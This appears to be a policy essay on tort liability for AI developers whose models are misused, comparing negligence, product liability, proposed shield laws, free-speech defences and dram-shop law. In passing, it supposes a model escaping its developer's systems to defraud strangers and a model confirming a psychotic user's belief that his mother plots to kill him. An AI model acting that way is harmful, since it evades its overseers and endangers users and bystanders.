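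Under strict liability, the developer would spend only $10 million. Its total cost would be $60 million, including an expected loss of $50 million from a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion. The other options would cost it $75 million and $205 million in total. Under negligence, it would choose the $50 million option if courts accepted that as reasonable, because it would then owe nothing. If courts demanded the $200 million option, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million option, but on his figures that incentive is too weak.

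### How far the duty to guard against misuse runs

Some people in the industry think the developer of a general model should never be liable for what others do with it. Ramakrishnan calls this indefensible, both as a reading of the law and in principle. In his example, a user kills himself with information from a model, and the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of his distress. He thinks courts might set a high bar before letting a jury hear such a claim, but should not rule it out in every case.

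Ramakrishnan leaves open how far the duty extends. Lawsuits are expensive and juries make mistakes, so even a careful developer may withhold useful abilities for fear of being sued. Judges may therefore need to dismiss many misuse claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. He does not specify which claims should survive, and a judge who dismissed them freely could end up close to the immunity Ramakrishnan rejects.

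Foreseeability is just as uncertain. A provider may argue that it could not have foreseen a malicious prompt, but Choi noted that courts have sometimes held hijackers foreseeable. He thought a developer would have a stronger argument if someone else had retrained the model and it then behaved quite differently. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to reach different answers, which may come slowly because most viable tort claims settle before judgment.

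### Product liability

Some victims may also be able to sue under *product liability*, the law on injuries caused by defective goods. This law began as a strict rule for cases such as a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack, where the maker pays however careful it was. When the complaint is about the product's design, most courts now ask whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

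The *Restatement* is more demanding because it requires the plaintiff to identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a version of the product that would have reduced the danger while keeping the useful features. For a chatbot, that might be the same model with a misuse filter or with different standing instructions from the developer. Sharkey (2024) observed in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that few courts have adopted this requirement. California is easier on plaintiffs because once they show that the design was a substantial factor in the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

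This depends on whether a model is a product. Courts have traditionally not applied product liability to services, and they disagree about software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product. A Missouri appeals court reached the same conclusion about a ride-hailing app, but a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products.

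Sharkey argues that courts should ask whether a thing exposes society to grave, widespread harm, as AI does, rather than whether it is tangible. She also thinks product liability can cover dangers that other people add. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that makers of turbines and other ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others installed. Sharkey suggests that, by analogy, the maker of an image generator may have to act when it learns that users are retraining it on child sexual abuse material. The analogy is strained because the Court's rule covered products that require the dangerous part, and an image generator works without such retraining.

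Choi doubts that "product" is the right word for something that teams of people manage in real time. Ramakrishnan worries that talk of design would distract jurors from what matters. If the employees who review suspicious accounts miss an obvious attacker, for example, the company was careless even if the model could not have been designed any better. Product liability also covers only sale or commercial distribution, so it would not apply if a thief stole the weights or if a developer published them with no commercial motive. Negligence could apply in both cases. Ramakrishnan is nevertheless open to product liability as a supplement.

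Victims of misuse may also have trouble proving a design defect in courts that judge a design by what the product's buyers expect, because the model may do exactly what the misuser expects. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a suit over the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a design claim against a fertilizer maker because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect.

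### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Congress could settle whether a model is a product. *S. 2937*, the AI LEAD Act, would let people harmed by AI systems bring product liability claims in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the last recorded action.

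Under the bill, a developer would be liable for carelessness in its design or warnings and for breaking an express promise about the system. It would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A developer therefore could not avoid liability just by showing that a user had misused the system, if that misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

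To prove a defective design, a plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. A developer accused of enabling a shooting would presumably argue that shootings ordinarily result from the shooter's decision rather than a product defect.

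A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification of the system. That exception does not cover claims of careless design, so a developer of open weights could still face the argument that it should have expected users to remove its safeguards.

A summary by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for personal or commercial use, or for use by others. A deployer who substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it, would be liable as if he had developed it. The definition seems to cover a user who misuses the system, but if that user has no money, holding him liable does not help the victim.

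The U.S. Senate bill addresses only the developer's insolvency. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could hold the deployer liable to the same extent, and the deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer. For example, an American company that hosts a foreign firm's open-weight model could have to pay for that model's defects. If the developer is in court and able to pay, a deployer that did nothing else wrong could have itself dismissed from the case.

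No matching rule makes a solvent developer cover what an insolvent misuser owes. If both contributed to the harm, each would be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion that its own conduct caused. Courts would have to work out what that means, because joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole award.

Other proposals also favor victims. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill for states (2026) would treat the most advanced models as products and allow joint and several liability along the supply chain. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

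### The European rule

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers AI systems, including those that people use over a network. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have to write it into their national law.

Under the directive, a victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A planned killing does not fit that description well, so a victim would probably have to argue that people are entitled to expect a model to have safeguards against requests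 for help with killing.

If the victim proves a defect, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness in the product. The manufacturer can seek a contribution from the third party under national law, but it bears the loss if the third party cannot pay. This is the most valuable part of the directive for victims of misuse by people who cannot pay.

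The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A researcher who publishes a model and earns nothing from it should be exempt. A company that charges for its software, or takes personal data in exchange, usually would not be. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. The exemption will be hard to apply to companies that give away weights to attract customers to their paid services, or that publish weights under a license restricting their use.

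### Proving carelessness from outside the laboratory

Critics of a negligence rule object that victims do not know which tests the company ran, what its staff warned about or who approved the release. Victims can learn some of this through *discovery*, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath.

Plaintiffs also have reason to look for the worst evidence, because proof of egregious conduct can increase the award. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch a model one day before a Google release. OpenAI responded that it had tested the model thoroughly.

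Documents are of limited use without experts to explain them. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the independent groups that test models have founders and staff who used to work for the leading developers, and that these groups depend on the developers for access. Few of their experts may be eager to testify for a plaintiff.

Liability can also discourage a company from gathering evidence, since its test results may later prove that it knew of a danger. A negligence rule partly counteracts this, because failing to test can itself be careless. Liability can similarly distort the choice of how to release a model. A hosted service can keep logs that connect a crime to its model, whereas victims may never discover which published model an attacker ran on his own computer. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish the weights, though under a negligence rule it must weigh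 that against the chance that a jury will find the release careless.

Reporting duties would give plaintiffs information before discovery. California and New York already require the developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse, so a plaintiff could compare what a company promised with what it did. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) described a draft House bill that would add reporting duties, compulsory outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. However, disclosures made under rules aimed at catastrophes may include little about how a company handled one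 violent user.

Courts could also presume carelessness from what the model did. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens only when somebody is careless. Ramakrishnan would extend this to a model that clearly malfunctions, for example by confirming a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. If the user then killed her, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Neither version would help a hacking victim much if the model wrote good code at the hacker's request, because that model did not malfunction.

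The European directive goes further by allowing a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence if a victim presents a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court will presume a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

American courts sometimes relax the proof of causation too. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was careless because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happened, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. This could help a plaintiff who can show that a provider was careless but cannot prove that better safeguards would have stopped the misuser. It would not help a plaintiff who does not know which company's model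 the misuser used.

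## The view that misuse is the user's responsibility alone

Some people object even to a negligence rule. They think the law should hold the person who chose to do harm responsible, and that a company supplying a general tool should pay only if it meant the harm or came close to meaning it.

### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches at Stanford and founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that could have made developers of very large models liable for catastrophic misuse. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) distinguished a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which somebody builds for a particular use. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications of it. Ng wrote that if motor makers had to pay whenever anyone did harm with a motor, they would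 either close down or sell motors too small for most purposes. Such a law might stop some bombs, but we would also lose the blenders and the dialysis machines.

Ng concluded that legislators should regulate applications. In an essay for Time, he added that a computer maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use its machines to hack into a bank. He praised the Defiance Act, a bill against sexual deepfakes that the US Senate had just passed. It would let victims sue the people who make or spread the images, though those people may have no money.

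Ng's argument works well against a rule that makes the developer pay for every misuse, and his example of tiny motors raises a version of Ramakrishnan's worry about over-cautious models. The argument works less well against negligence, which requires only reasonable care. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, relied on negligence, so a careful developer would have owed nothing under it. Ng's complaint that developers found the bill's requirements ambiguous is a better objection to negligence, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a jury will think reasonable.

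Ng's distinction is also unclear for a service like ChatGPT. He listed "a helpful chatbot" among the things people build with AI, which makes it an application. But a company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it makes both the motor and the blender in Ng's analogy. His distinction is therefore most useful to a developer that publishes its weights or sells access to other businesses.

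### Ball's bargain

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to protect developers from lawsuits over user misuse, but only if they accept outside supervision. Dean Ball was then a fellow at the Mercatus Center and at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI. His plan works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies to write safety standards. These bodies must have technical expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
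2. A developer may choose to join one of them. The body certifies that the developer meets its standards and audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer is immune from all tort claims over harm that its users do.
4. The developer loses this immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws its certificate.

The commission can also cancel a private body's license, and every developer certified by that body then loses its protection. Ball included this to discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body, where one company's disaster could end the protection of all the others.

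The immunity would cover only misuse by others. An injured employee or visitor could still sue, and the developer would still have to obey civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from the company's systems and defrauded strangers. Ball also offered weaker versions. Lawmakers could limit the immunity to incidents below a set number of deaths or amount of damage, such as $500 million. Above the limit, the developer might have only a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had been careful until the evidence showed otherwise.

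Ball wants developers to bear some of the cost of preventing misuse, and he called it "fundamentally unjust" to leave the whole burden to the police and the taxpayer. But he objects to letting juries decide how much developers should bear. In the earlier example, a filter that cost $2 million a year prevented $3 million of expected harm, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. Under Ball's plan, that developer would owe nothing if its private regulator had not required the filter, unless leaving it out was grossly negligent.

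### Why Ball distrusts the courts

Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. People defrauded over the telephone cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used its electricity to run a computer. Ball writes that legislatures protected these industries, many of which they regulate heavily, because so many activities depend on the networks that liability for misuse would make their owners pay for the wrongs of a whole society.

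He thinks the problem is worse for AI because negligence depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. Intelligence goes into almost everything people do, so a jury could call almost any misuse foreseeable. He imagines a world of apes where somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling the water. He argues that the business would not last long if the seller were liable for everything customers later did with their intelligence.

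His other reasons concern the courts themselves:

- **Unpredictable juries.** Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a ruling that could guide anybody else.
- **National rules from single cases.** The first real standards for AI might come from judges and jurors with no expertise, on whatever facts happened to reach trial. Ball fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months in their competition with China.
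- **Deep pockets.** Plaintiffs sue whoever has money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. Ball thinks that a person harmed through Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, however small its part.
- **Open weights.** A hosted model can always have stronger safeguards than a published one. A jury that compared them might find every open release careless, which would amount to strict liability.

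*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, raised the same concern about judges' lack of expertise. But it also warned of a shortage of qualified auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. Ball's private regulators could face both problems.

The telephone comparison is the weakest part of Ball's case. A phone company carries its customers' own words and does not listen to them, while a hosted model composes the reply, and the provider can read it and close the account. The point about deep pockets also supports provider liability, because a victim looks for a solvent defendant when the misuser has no money. A state can limit the provider's share through several liability. A ruling in one state does not bind courts in the other forty-nine, although a company might change its product everywhere to be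 safe. Ball's concern about open weights is harder to answer.

### Bills that would shield developers

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, began as a more generous version of this bargain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis, explained that under the original text a certificate from a private body would have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage except one of intentional misconduct, so even reckless companies would have been protected. In its example, a firm notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, keeps its cars on the road and kills a pedestrian. The family could have sued neither the firm nor the developer.

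At the committee's urging, the bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care. The bill stalled that year, and Fathom told reporters that it would change the proposed legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must take steps by 2028 to select and regulate independent organizations that assess AI systems. The summary no longer includes any presumption in the developer's favor.

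Illinois considered the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), under which a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on its tests, with redactions for trade secrets.

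SB 3444's thresholds nearly match those in the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill, which would make the developer strictly liable at about the point where SB 3444 would excuse it. SB 3444 would also have the odd result that people wounded by one gunman who used a chatbot could still sue for negligence, but the victims of a biological weapon that killed hundreds could not.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. A month later, an OpenAI representative told state senators that the company did not support the safe harbor and had backed the bill for its other provisions, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). An August 2026 tracker from the law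 firm Steptoe (2026) did not list SB 3444 among enacted laws. If the bill passed, it would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. In Ohio, a witness testifying on House Bill 628 described a draft provision that would give independently verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court, according to a summary by Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings.

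In Congress, developers are more likely to gain protection through *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state law. Because tort law is mostly state law, a broad enough preemption clause could end many lawsuits without mentioning immunity. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would override state AI laws but create a federal duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had published no text by mid-September. How much protection developers get will depend on the exact wording, because a bill can override state AI statutes and still allow ordinary negligence suits.

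By September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November and began preparing bills on company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Congress is therefore less likely to pass a federal liability shield soon like the one it gave gun makers in 2005.

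### Whether a model is like a book

A provider may not need a new statute to shield it if the First Amendment's protection of free speech already covers what its model writes. American courts seldom hold publishers liable for what readers do with general knowledge. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. On this reasoning, a company whose model explains how a lock works should be no more liable to a burglary victim than the publisher of a locksmith's handbook.

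*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned the limits of that protection. Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill his former wife and their disabled son so that Horn would inherit the money from the boy's injury settlement. Perry killed them both, along with the boy's nurse, and followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that he had bought from Paladin. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding the murders.

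To get an early ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin conceded that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book to plan murders for hire. It argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The trial judge agreed, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that a person who intentionally helps a murderer has no constitutional defense merely because the help consisted of words. Paladin settled before trial.

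Paladin's concession of intent made the case unusually easy for the plaintiffs, but the court thought a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book itself. It also cautioned that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability if a publisher merely foresaw, or even knew, that somebody could misuse its information. An AI company that forbids violent uses and trains its model to refuse them is in a much better position than Paladin. If courts treat a model's answers as the company's speech, plaintiffs who complain about those answers will have a weak case under *Rice* unless they can show intent, which the Supreme Court also requires in copyright suits against internet providers.

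But the comparison with a book has limits. A publisher sells everyone the same text without knowing what each reader intends, while a chatbot writes a new answer for one person, who may already have described his plan. Nobody at the company wrote that answer or chose to publish it, so it is debatable whose speech it is. In *Winter*, the court contrasted the mushroom book with aeronautical charts, which judges treat as products because pilots use them as instruments. Working malicious code is closer to a chart, and an agent that breaks into a computer is taking an action rather than explaining something. A claim that the company should have closed a dangerous account is also not a complaint about speech.

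In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suit over a teenage chatbot user's suicide, the company raised a free speech defense early in the case. The trial judge accepted that it could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives internet companies another defense. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from someone else, which is why a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue its author but not Facebook.

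Section 230 protects a company only for content from "another information content provider", and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a model writes a paragraph, the company that built and runs it seems at least partly responsible for creating that paragraph. The company could reply that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, at the user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that AI-generated content would fall outside the protection, and the two legislators who wrote section 230 have said the same.

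Plaintiffs can also avoid section 230 by challenging a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), two teenagers and a friend died in a speeding car, allegedly because an app feature that displayed their speed had encouraged them to drive fast. A federal appeals court allowed the parents' suit to proceed because it concerned what Snap had built, not what a user had posted. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball discussed the case and warned developers not to count on software's traditional freedom from lawsuits.

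Providers can win without section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied ordinary libel law to reject a radio host's claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. Congress may also rewrite the statute. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would change both section 230 and AI liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

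### Who bears the loss

If the user who caused the harm cannot pay and the provider is not liable, the victim bears the whole loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis raised this objection to immunity in general, noting that it forces injured people to absorb losses they are not responsible for. It also argued that a certified developer would have little reason to do more than certification required.

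Defenders of a liability shield can point to criminal law, which Ball expects to remain the main response to misuse. Prosecution may deter or punish a misuser, but billions of dollars in federal restitution are uncollectible, which suggests that prosecution often leaves the victim unpaid.

Public compensation is a better answer. Ball cited estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. The federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, funded by a tax on vaccines, delivers about 85 percent of its money to victims. But Ball's framework includes no such fund for AI, so a certified developer's immunity leaves the victim with neither damages from the developer nor compensation from a fund. Every state has a compensation program for crime victims, though the limits are usually far below the cost of a crippling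 injury.

In his earlier essay, Ball suggested that AI agents could negotiate contracts between developers and their business customers. The contracts would include terms for compensating injured bystanders, and developers who took part would be immune from tort claims. One reader objected that the hard cases involve a careless developer and a stranger who never agreed to any contract. Such contracts might protect people from a careless hospital or florist, but a murderer is unlikely to arrange compensation for his victims.

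The strongest reply is that regulation prevents injuries. An auditor can find a missing safeguard before anybody gets hurt, whereas a lawsuit requires a victim with a lawyer and enough evidence. This is a good argument for audits, but not for giving developers immunity in exchange. California's trial lawyers told the committee that a company that follows sound standards can already use that fact to show reasonable care. Ball's plan includes immunity because it is voluntary and developers need a reason to join, but a legislature can make audits compulsory. Steptoe lists Illinois's SB 315 as enacted, and Miller described it as requiring outside audits of the largest developers.

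## Must the supplier know this customer is dangerous? Bars and lenders

Courts dealt with wrongdoers who could not pay long before AI, most often in cases about bars. A drunk driver can do far more damage than his insurance covers, and, as Justia's *Dram Shop Laws* explains, the victim may then look for somebody else to sue. The obvious choice is the bar that served the driver, and *dram shop law* determines when the bar must pay. *Negligent entrustment* is a broader rule about people who supply a car, a gun or another dangerous object to somebody unfit to use it.

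The rules for bars and lenders both generally apply the knowledge test, under which a supplier is liable if it knew, or should have known, that this customer was dangerous. They differ in how closely the supplier has to look, and states disagree about how much a bartender has to notice.

### How bars became liable

Judges traditionally held that drinking the alcohol, rather than selling it, caused whatever a drunk customer did next. A person hurt by a drunk customer away from the bar therefore ordinarily had no claim against the seller, according to Coolidge and Murphy in *Sale of Intoxicating Liquor as Proximate Cause of Inebriate's Tort*. The rule protected even sellers who had blatantly broken the laws against serving drunk or underage customers, according to Holder, Wagenaar and colleagues (1990) in *Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability and the Reduction of Alcohol-Related Problems*, a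 study for the federal traffic safety agency. A few legislatures had made exceptions by statute, some before Prohibition, but elsewhere only the drinker was liable.

In *Rappaport v. Nichols* (1959), the Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected the old rule. Robert Nichols, who was eighteen and too young to drink legally, visited four Newark taverns one night in November 1957. He left the last one at about two in the morning and within twenty minutes crashed into a car driven by Arthur Rappaport, who died. Rappaport's estate sued the taverns, and the trial judge dismissed the claim because New Jersey law did not recognize it.

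The justices unanimously reinstated the lawsuit. They reasoned that it is careless to serve someone who is visibly drunk, or whom the seller should recognize as a minor, because of what that customer is likely to do next. People drive to and from taverns, so a crash is one of the risks the seller creates. The driver's own carelessness therefore does not end the seller's responsibility, and a jury may find that both the driver and the seller caused the death. The justices compared the taverns to a car owner who lends his car to a drunk and a cab driver who leaves the key in an unattended taxi that a thief then crashes, both of whom courts had already held liable.

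Iowa's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result a year earlier. It accepted that a drunk might foreseeably hurt himself, but thought it unclear that he would naturally drive a car into somebody else or commit an assault. The New Jersey justices were not convinced by this distinction. They also quoted a Pennsylvania decision, made under an old statute, which had no doubt that an innkeeper would be liable if he plied a minor with whiskey until the boy became aggressive and stabbed someone. So their reasoning could extend to violence as well as bad driving.

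The taverns complained that liability would be an "inconceivable" burden. The court replied that they could always avoid liability by taking care. A seller who had no reason to think a customer was drunk or underage would owe nothing, and the ruling covered only businesses licensed to sell alcohol. In 2020, the same court, the Supreme Court of New Jersey, held that a person who makes his home available for underage drinking can also owe a duty to a crash victim, but only if the guest became visibly drunk there and would foreseeably drive.

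Cahn's *New Common Law Dramshop Rule* (1960) observed that *Rappaport* went against the law in the vast majority of states. Other courts adopted its approach mainly after the campaign against drunk driving began in the 1970s. The insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2013) reported that 44 states and the District of Columbia had some kind of dram shop law by January 2009.

### How much a seller has to notice

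These laws vary a great deal. Illinois has one of the strictest standards and also one of the lowest limits on what a victim can collect. Anyone injured by an intoxicated person can sue a seller whose alcohol caused the intoxication, without having to show that the customer looked drunk or that the bartender was careless. In 1998, the legislature limited the award to $45,000 for an injured person, rising each year with inflation. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so the limit is probably still below $100,000, a small part of the cost of a crippling injury.

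A low cap undoes much of the incentive that strict liability is meant to create. A bar that can lose at most $90,000 over a $1 million injury is much like the homeowner with few assets and an icy path. Holder and colleagues had seven specialists rate how much the features of each state's law exposed sellers to lawsuits. Strict liability added 9.7 points to a state's score, and a limit below $100,000 subtracted 8.6. Illinois scored 43.4 in 1988, close to the national average of 42.9.

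New Jersey holds a bar liable only if it was careless, judged by what the bartender noticed or should have noticed. Texas briefly had a similar rule after *El Chico v. Poole* (1987), in which its Supreme Court held that bars must not serve customers they know or should know are drunk. The legislature replaced that rule for adult customers the same year. A victim must now show that it was apparent to the seller that the customer was "obviously intoxicated to the extent that he presented a clear danger". Indiana went further in 1988 and required that the server have "actual knowledge" that the customer was visibly drunk.

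California has nearly abolished the claim. Its Supreme Court began allowing suits against bars in 1971, but in 1978 the legislature declared that drinking alcohol, not serving it, is the legal cause of the injuries that follow. A bar there can serve an obviously drunk adult and not be liable to the people he hits on the way home. The main exception for commercial sellers is serving an obviously drunk minor. Holder and colleagues gave California 43.2 points, almost the same as Illinois, so the scores are a rough guide at best.

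Legislatures elsewhere have also been reducing alcohol sellers' liability. A study covered in Medical Xpress' *Fewer states holding alcohol retailers responsible for harms from illegal service* (2013) found that this liability eroded gradually from 1989 to 2011. ChangeLab Solutions' *2021 PSR Update* (2021), which checked for later changes, counted any increase in the evidence that victims need as a "major limitation".

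Texas also gives bars a defense that resembles Ball's proposed bargain for AI developers. The actions of an employee who serves a drunk customer do not count against the employer if three things are true:

- the employer requires its staff to attend a server training course approved by the state;
- the employee in question actually attended;
- the employer did not directly or indirectly encourage the employee to break the law.

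Holder and colleagues expected such incentives to prevent more drunk driving in the long run than liability alone. Their data could not test this, because the drop in crashes they found in Texas began years before the defense existed. Later evidence on training is mixed. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking*, a review of prevention policies, found that courses sometimes change servers' attitudes but rarely do much to reduce illegal sales, although crashes fell significantly after one state made training compulsory. A defense like this may reward a business for completing a course whether or not its staff then turn drunk customers away.

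### Proving that the customer looked drunk

Most of these rules depend on how the customer looked to the bartender, at a time when nobody was thinking about a lawsuit. The best evidence is security video or a witness who saw him stumble or heard him slur his words. Receipts can show how many drinks he bought and how quickly. But his companions may have been drunk themselves, and the bartender has a strong incentive to remember him as sober.

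Victims therefore often rely on blood tests. Suppose the police measure a driver's blood alcohol at 0.17 percent two hours after he left the bar. The body clears roughly 0.015 percentage points an hour, so a toxicologist can estimate that he left with about 0.20 percent, two and a half times the usual legal limit for driving. The toxicologist can testify that most people look drunk at that level. But a heavy drinker may seem fairly normal at 0.20 percent, and courts disagree about whether such testimony is enough by itself. It is especially weak if the victim has to prove what the bartender actually knew.

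A legislature or regulator can make proof easier by turning a measurement into a presumption. *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of New Mexico, where a customer's alcohol reading of 0.14 percent within ninety minutes of leaving a bar is presumptive evidence, in proceedings over the bar's license, that the bar broke the law. The state then doesn't have to argue about how the customer looked, but the rule may be unfair to a bartender whose customer hid his condition well or had been drinking somewhere else.

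### Whether the threat of liability prevents deaths

Dram shop law is useful for the AI debate partly because researchers have tried to measure its effects. In Texas, they could compare crashes before and after bars suddenly had reason to fear lawsuits. Nobody had established that a Texas bar could be liable to a drunk driver's victim until two families sued, in January 1983 and November 1984. Newspapers and the bar trade's journal covered the suits widely.

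Wagenaar and Holder (1991), in *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries*, counted the single-vehicle nighttime crashes that injured someone each month from 1978 through 1988, since many such crashes involve alcohol. They estimated how far the count departed from its usual pattern after each suit, adjusting for nationwide trends and for other changes in Texas law, including tougher penalties for drunk driving, compulsory seat belts and a higher drinking age. These crashes fell by 6.5 percent after the first suit and by another 5.3 percent after the second, or about 11 percent in all.

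The drops came when the families filed their suits, three to four years before the appeals courts ruled, so bar owners seem to have responded to the prospect of being sued rather than to a settled rule. If news coverage alone had caused the drops, they should have faded as the coverage did. Holder and colleagues tested for a fading effect, but a sudden and lasting drop fitted the data better. The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, a table of evidence behind a federal review, describes part of the Texas effect as temporary, which contradicts the researchers' own report.

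Rammohan and colleagues' estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.5 to 11.3 percent for the first drop and 0.4 to 10.1 percent for the second. The listed adjustments also leave out the Texas economy, which depended heavily on oil at a time when the price was falling, and people with less money drink out less and drive less. Holder and colleagues could not confirm the result in North Carolina, because the courts there recognized liability at nearly the same time as the state passed a major drunk-driving law. They called their Texas effects "modest" and asked others to repeat the study in more states.

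Rammohan and colleagues reviewed eleven studies, including the Texas one, for a federally supported panel on public health. Most compared crash deaths in states and years with and without dram shop liability, adjusting for factors such as alcohol taxes and the drinking age. In six studies, alcohol-related traffic deaths were lower where sellers were liable, by a median of 6.4 percent (range 3.7 to 11.3 percent). Two studies of all traffic deaths found a median reduction of 4.8 percent. Rammohan and colleagues judged the evidence strong.

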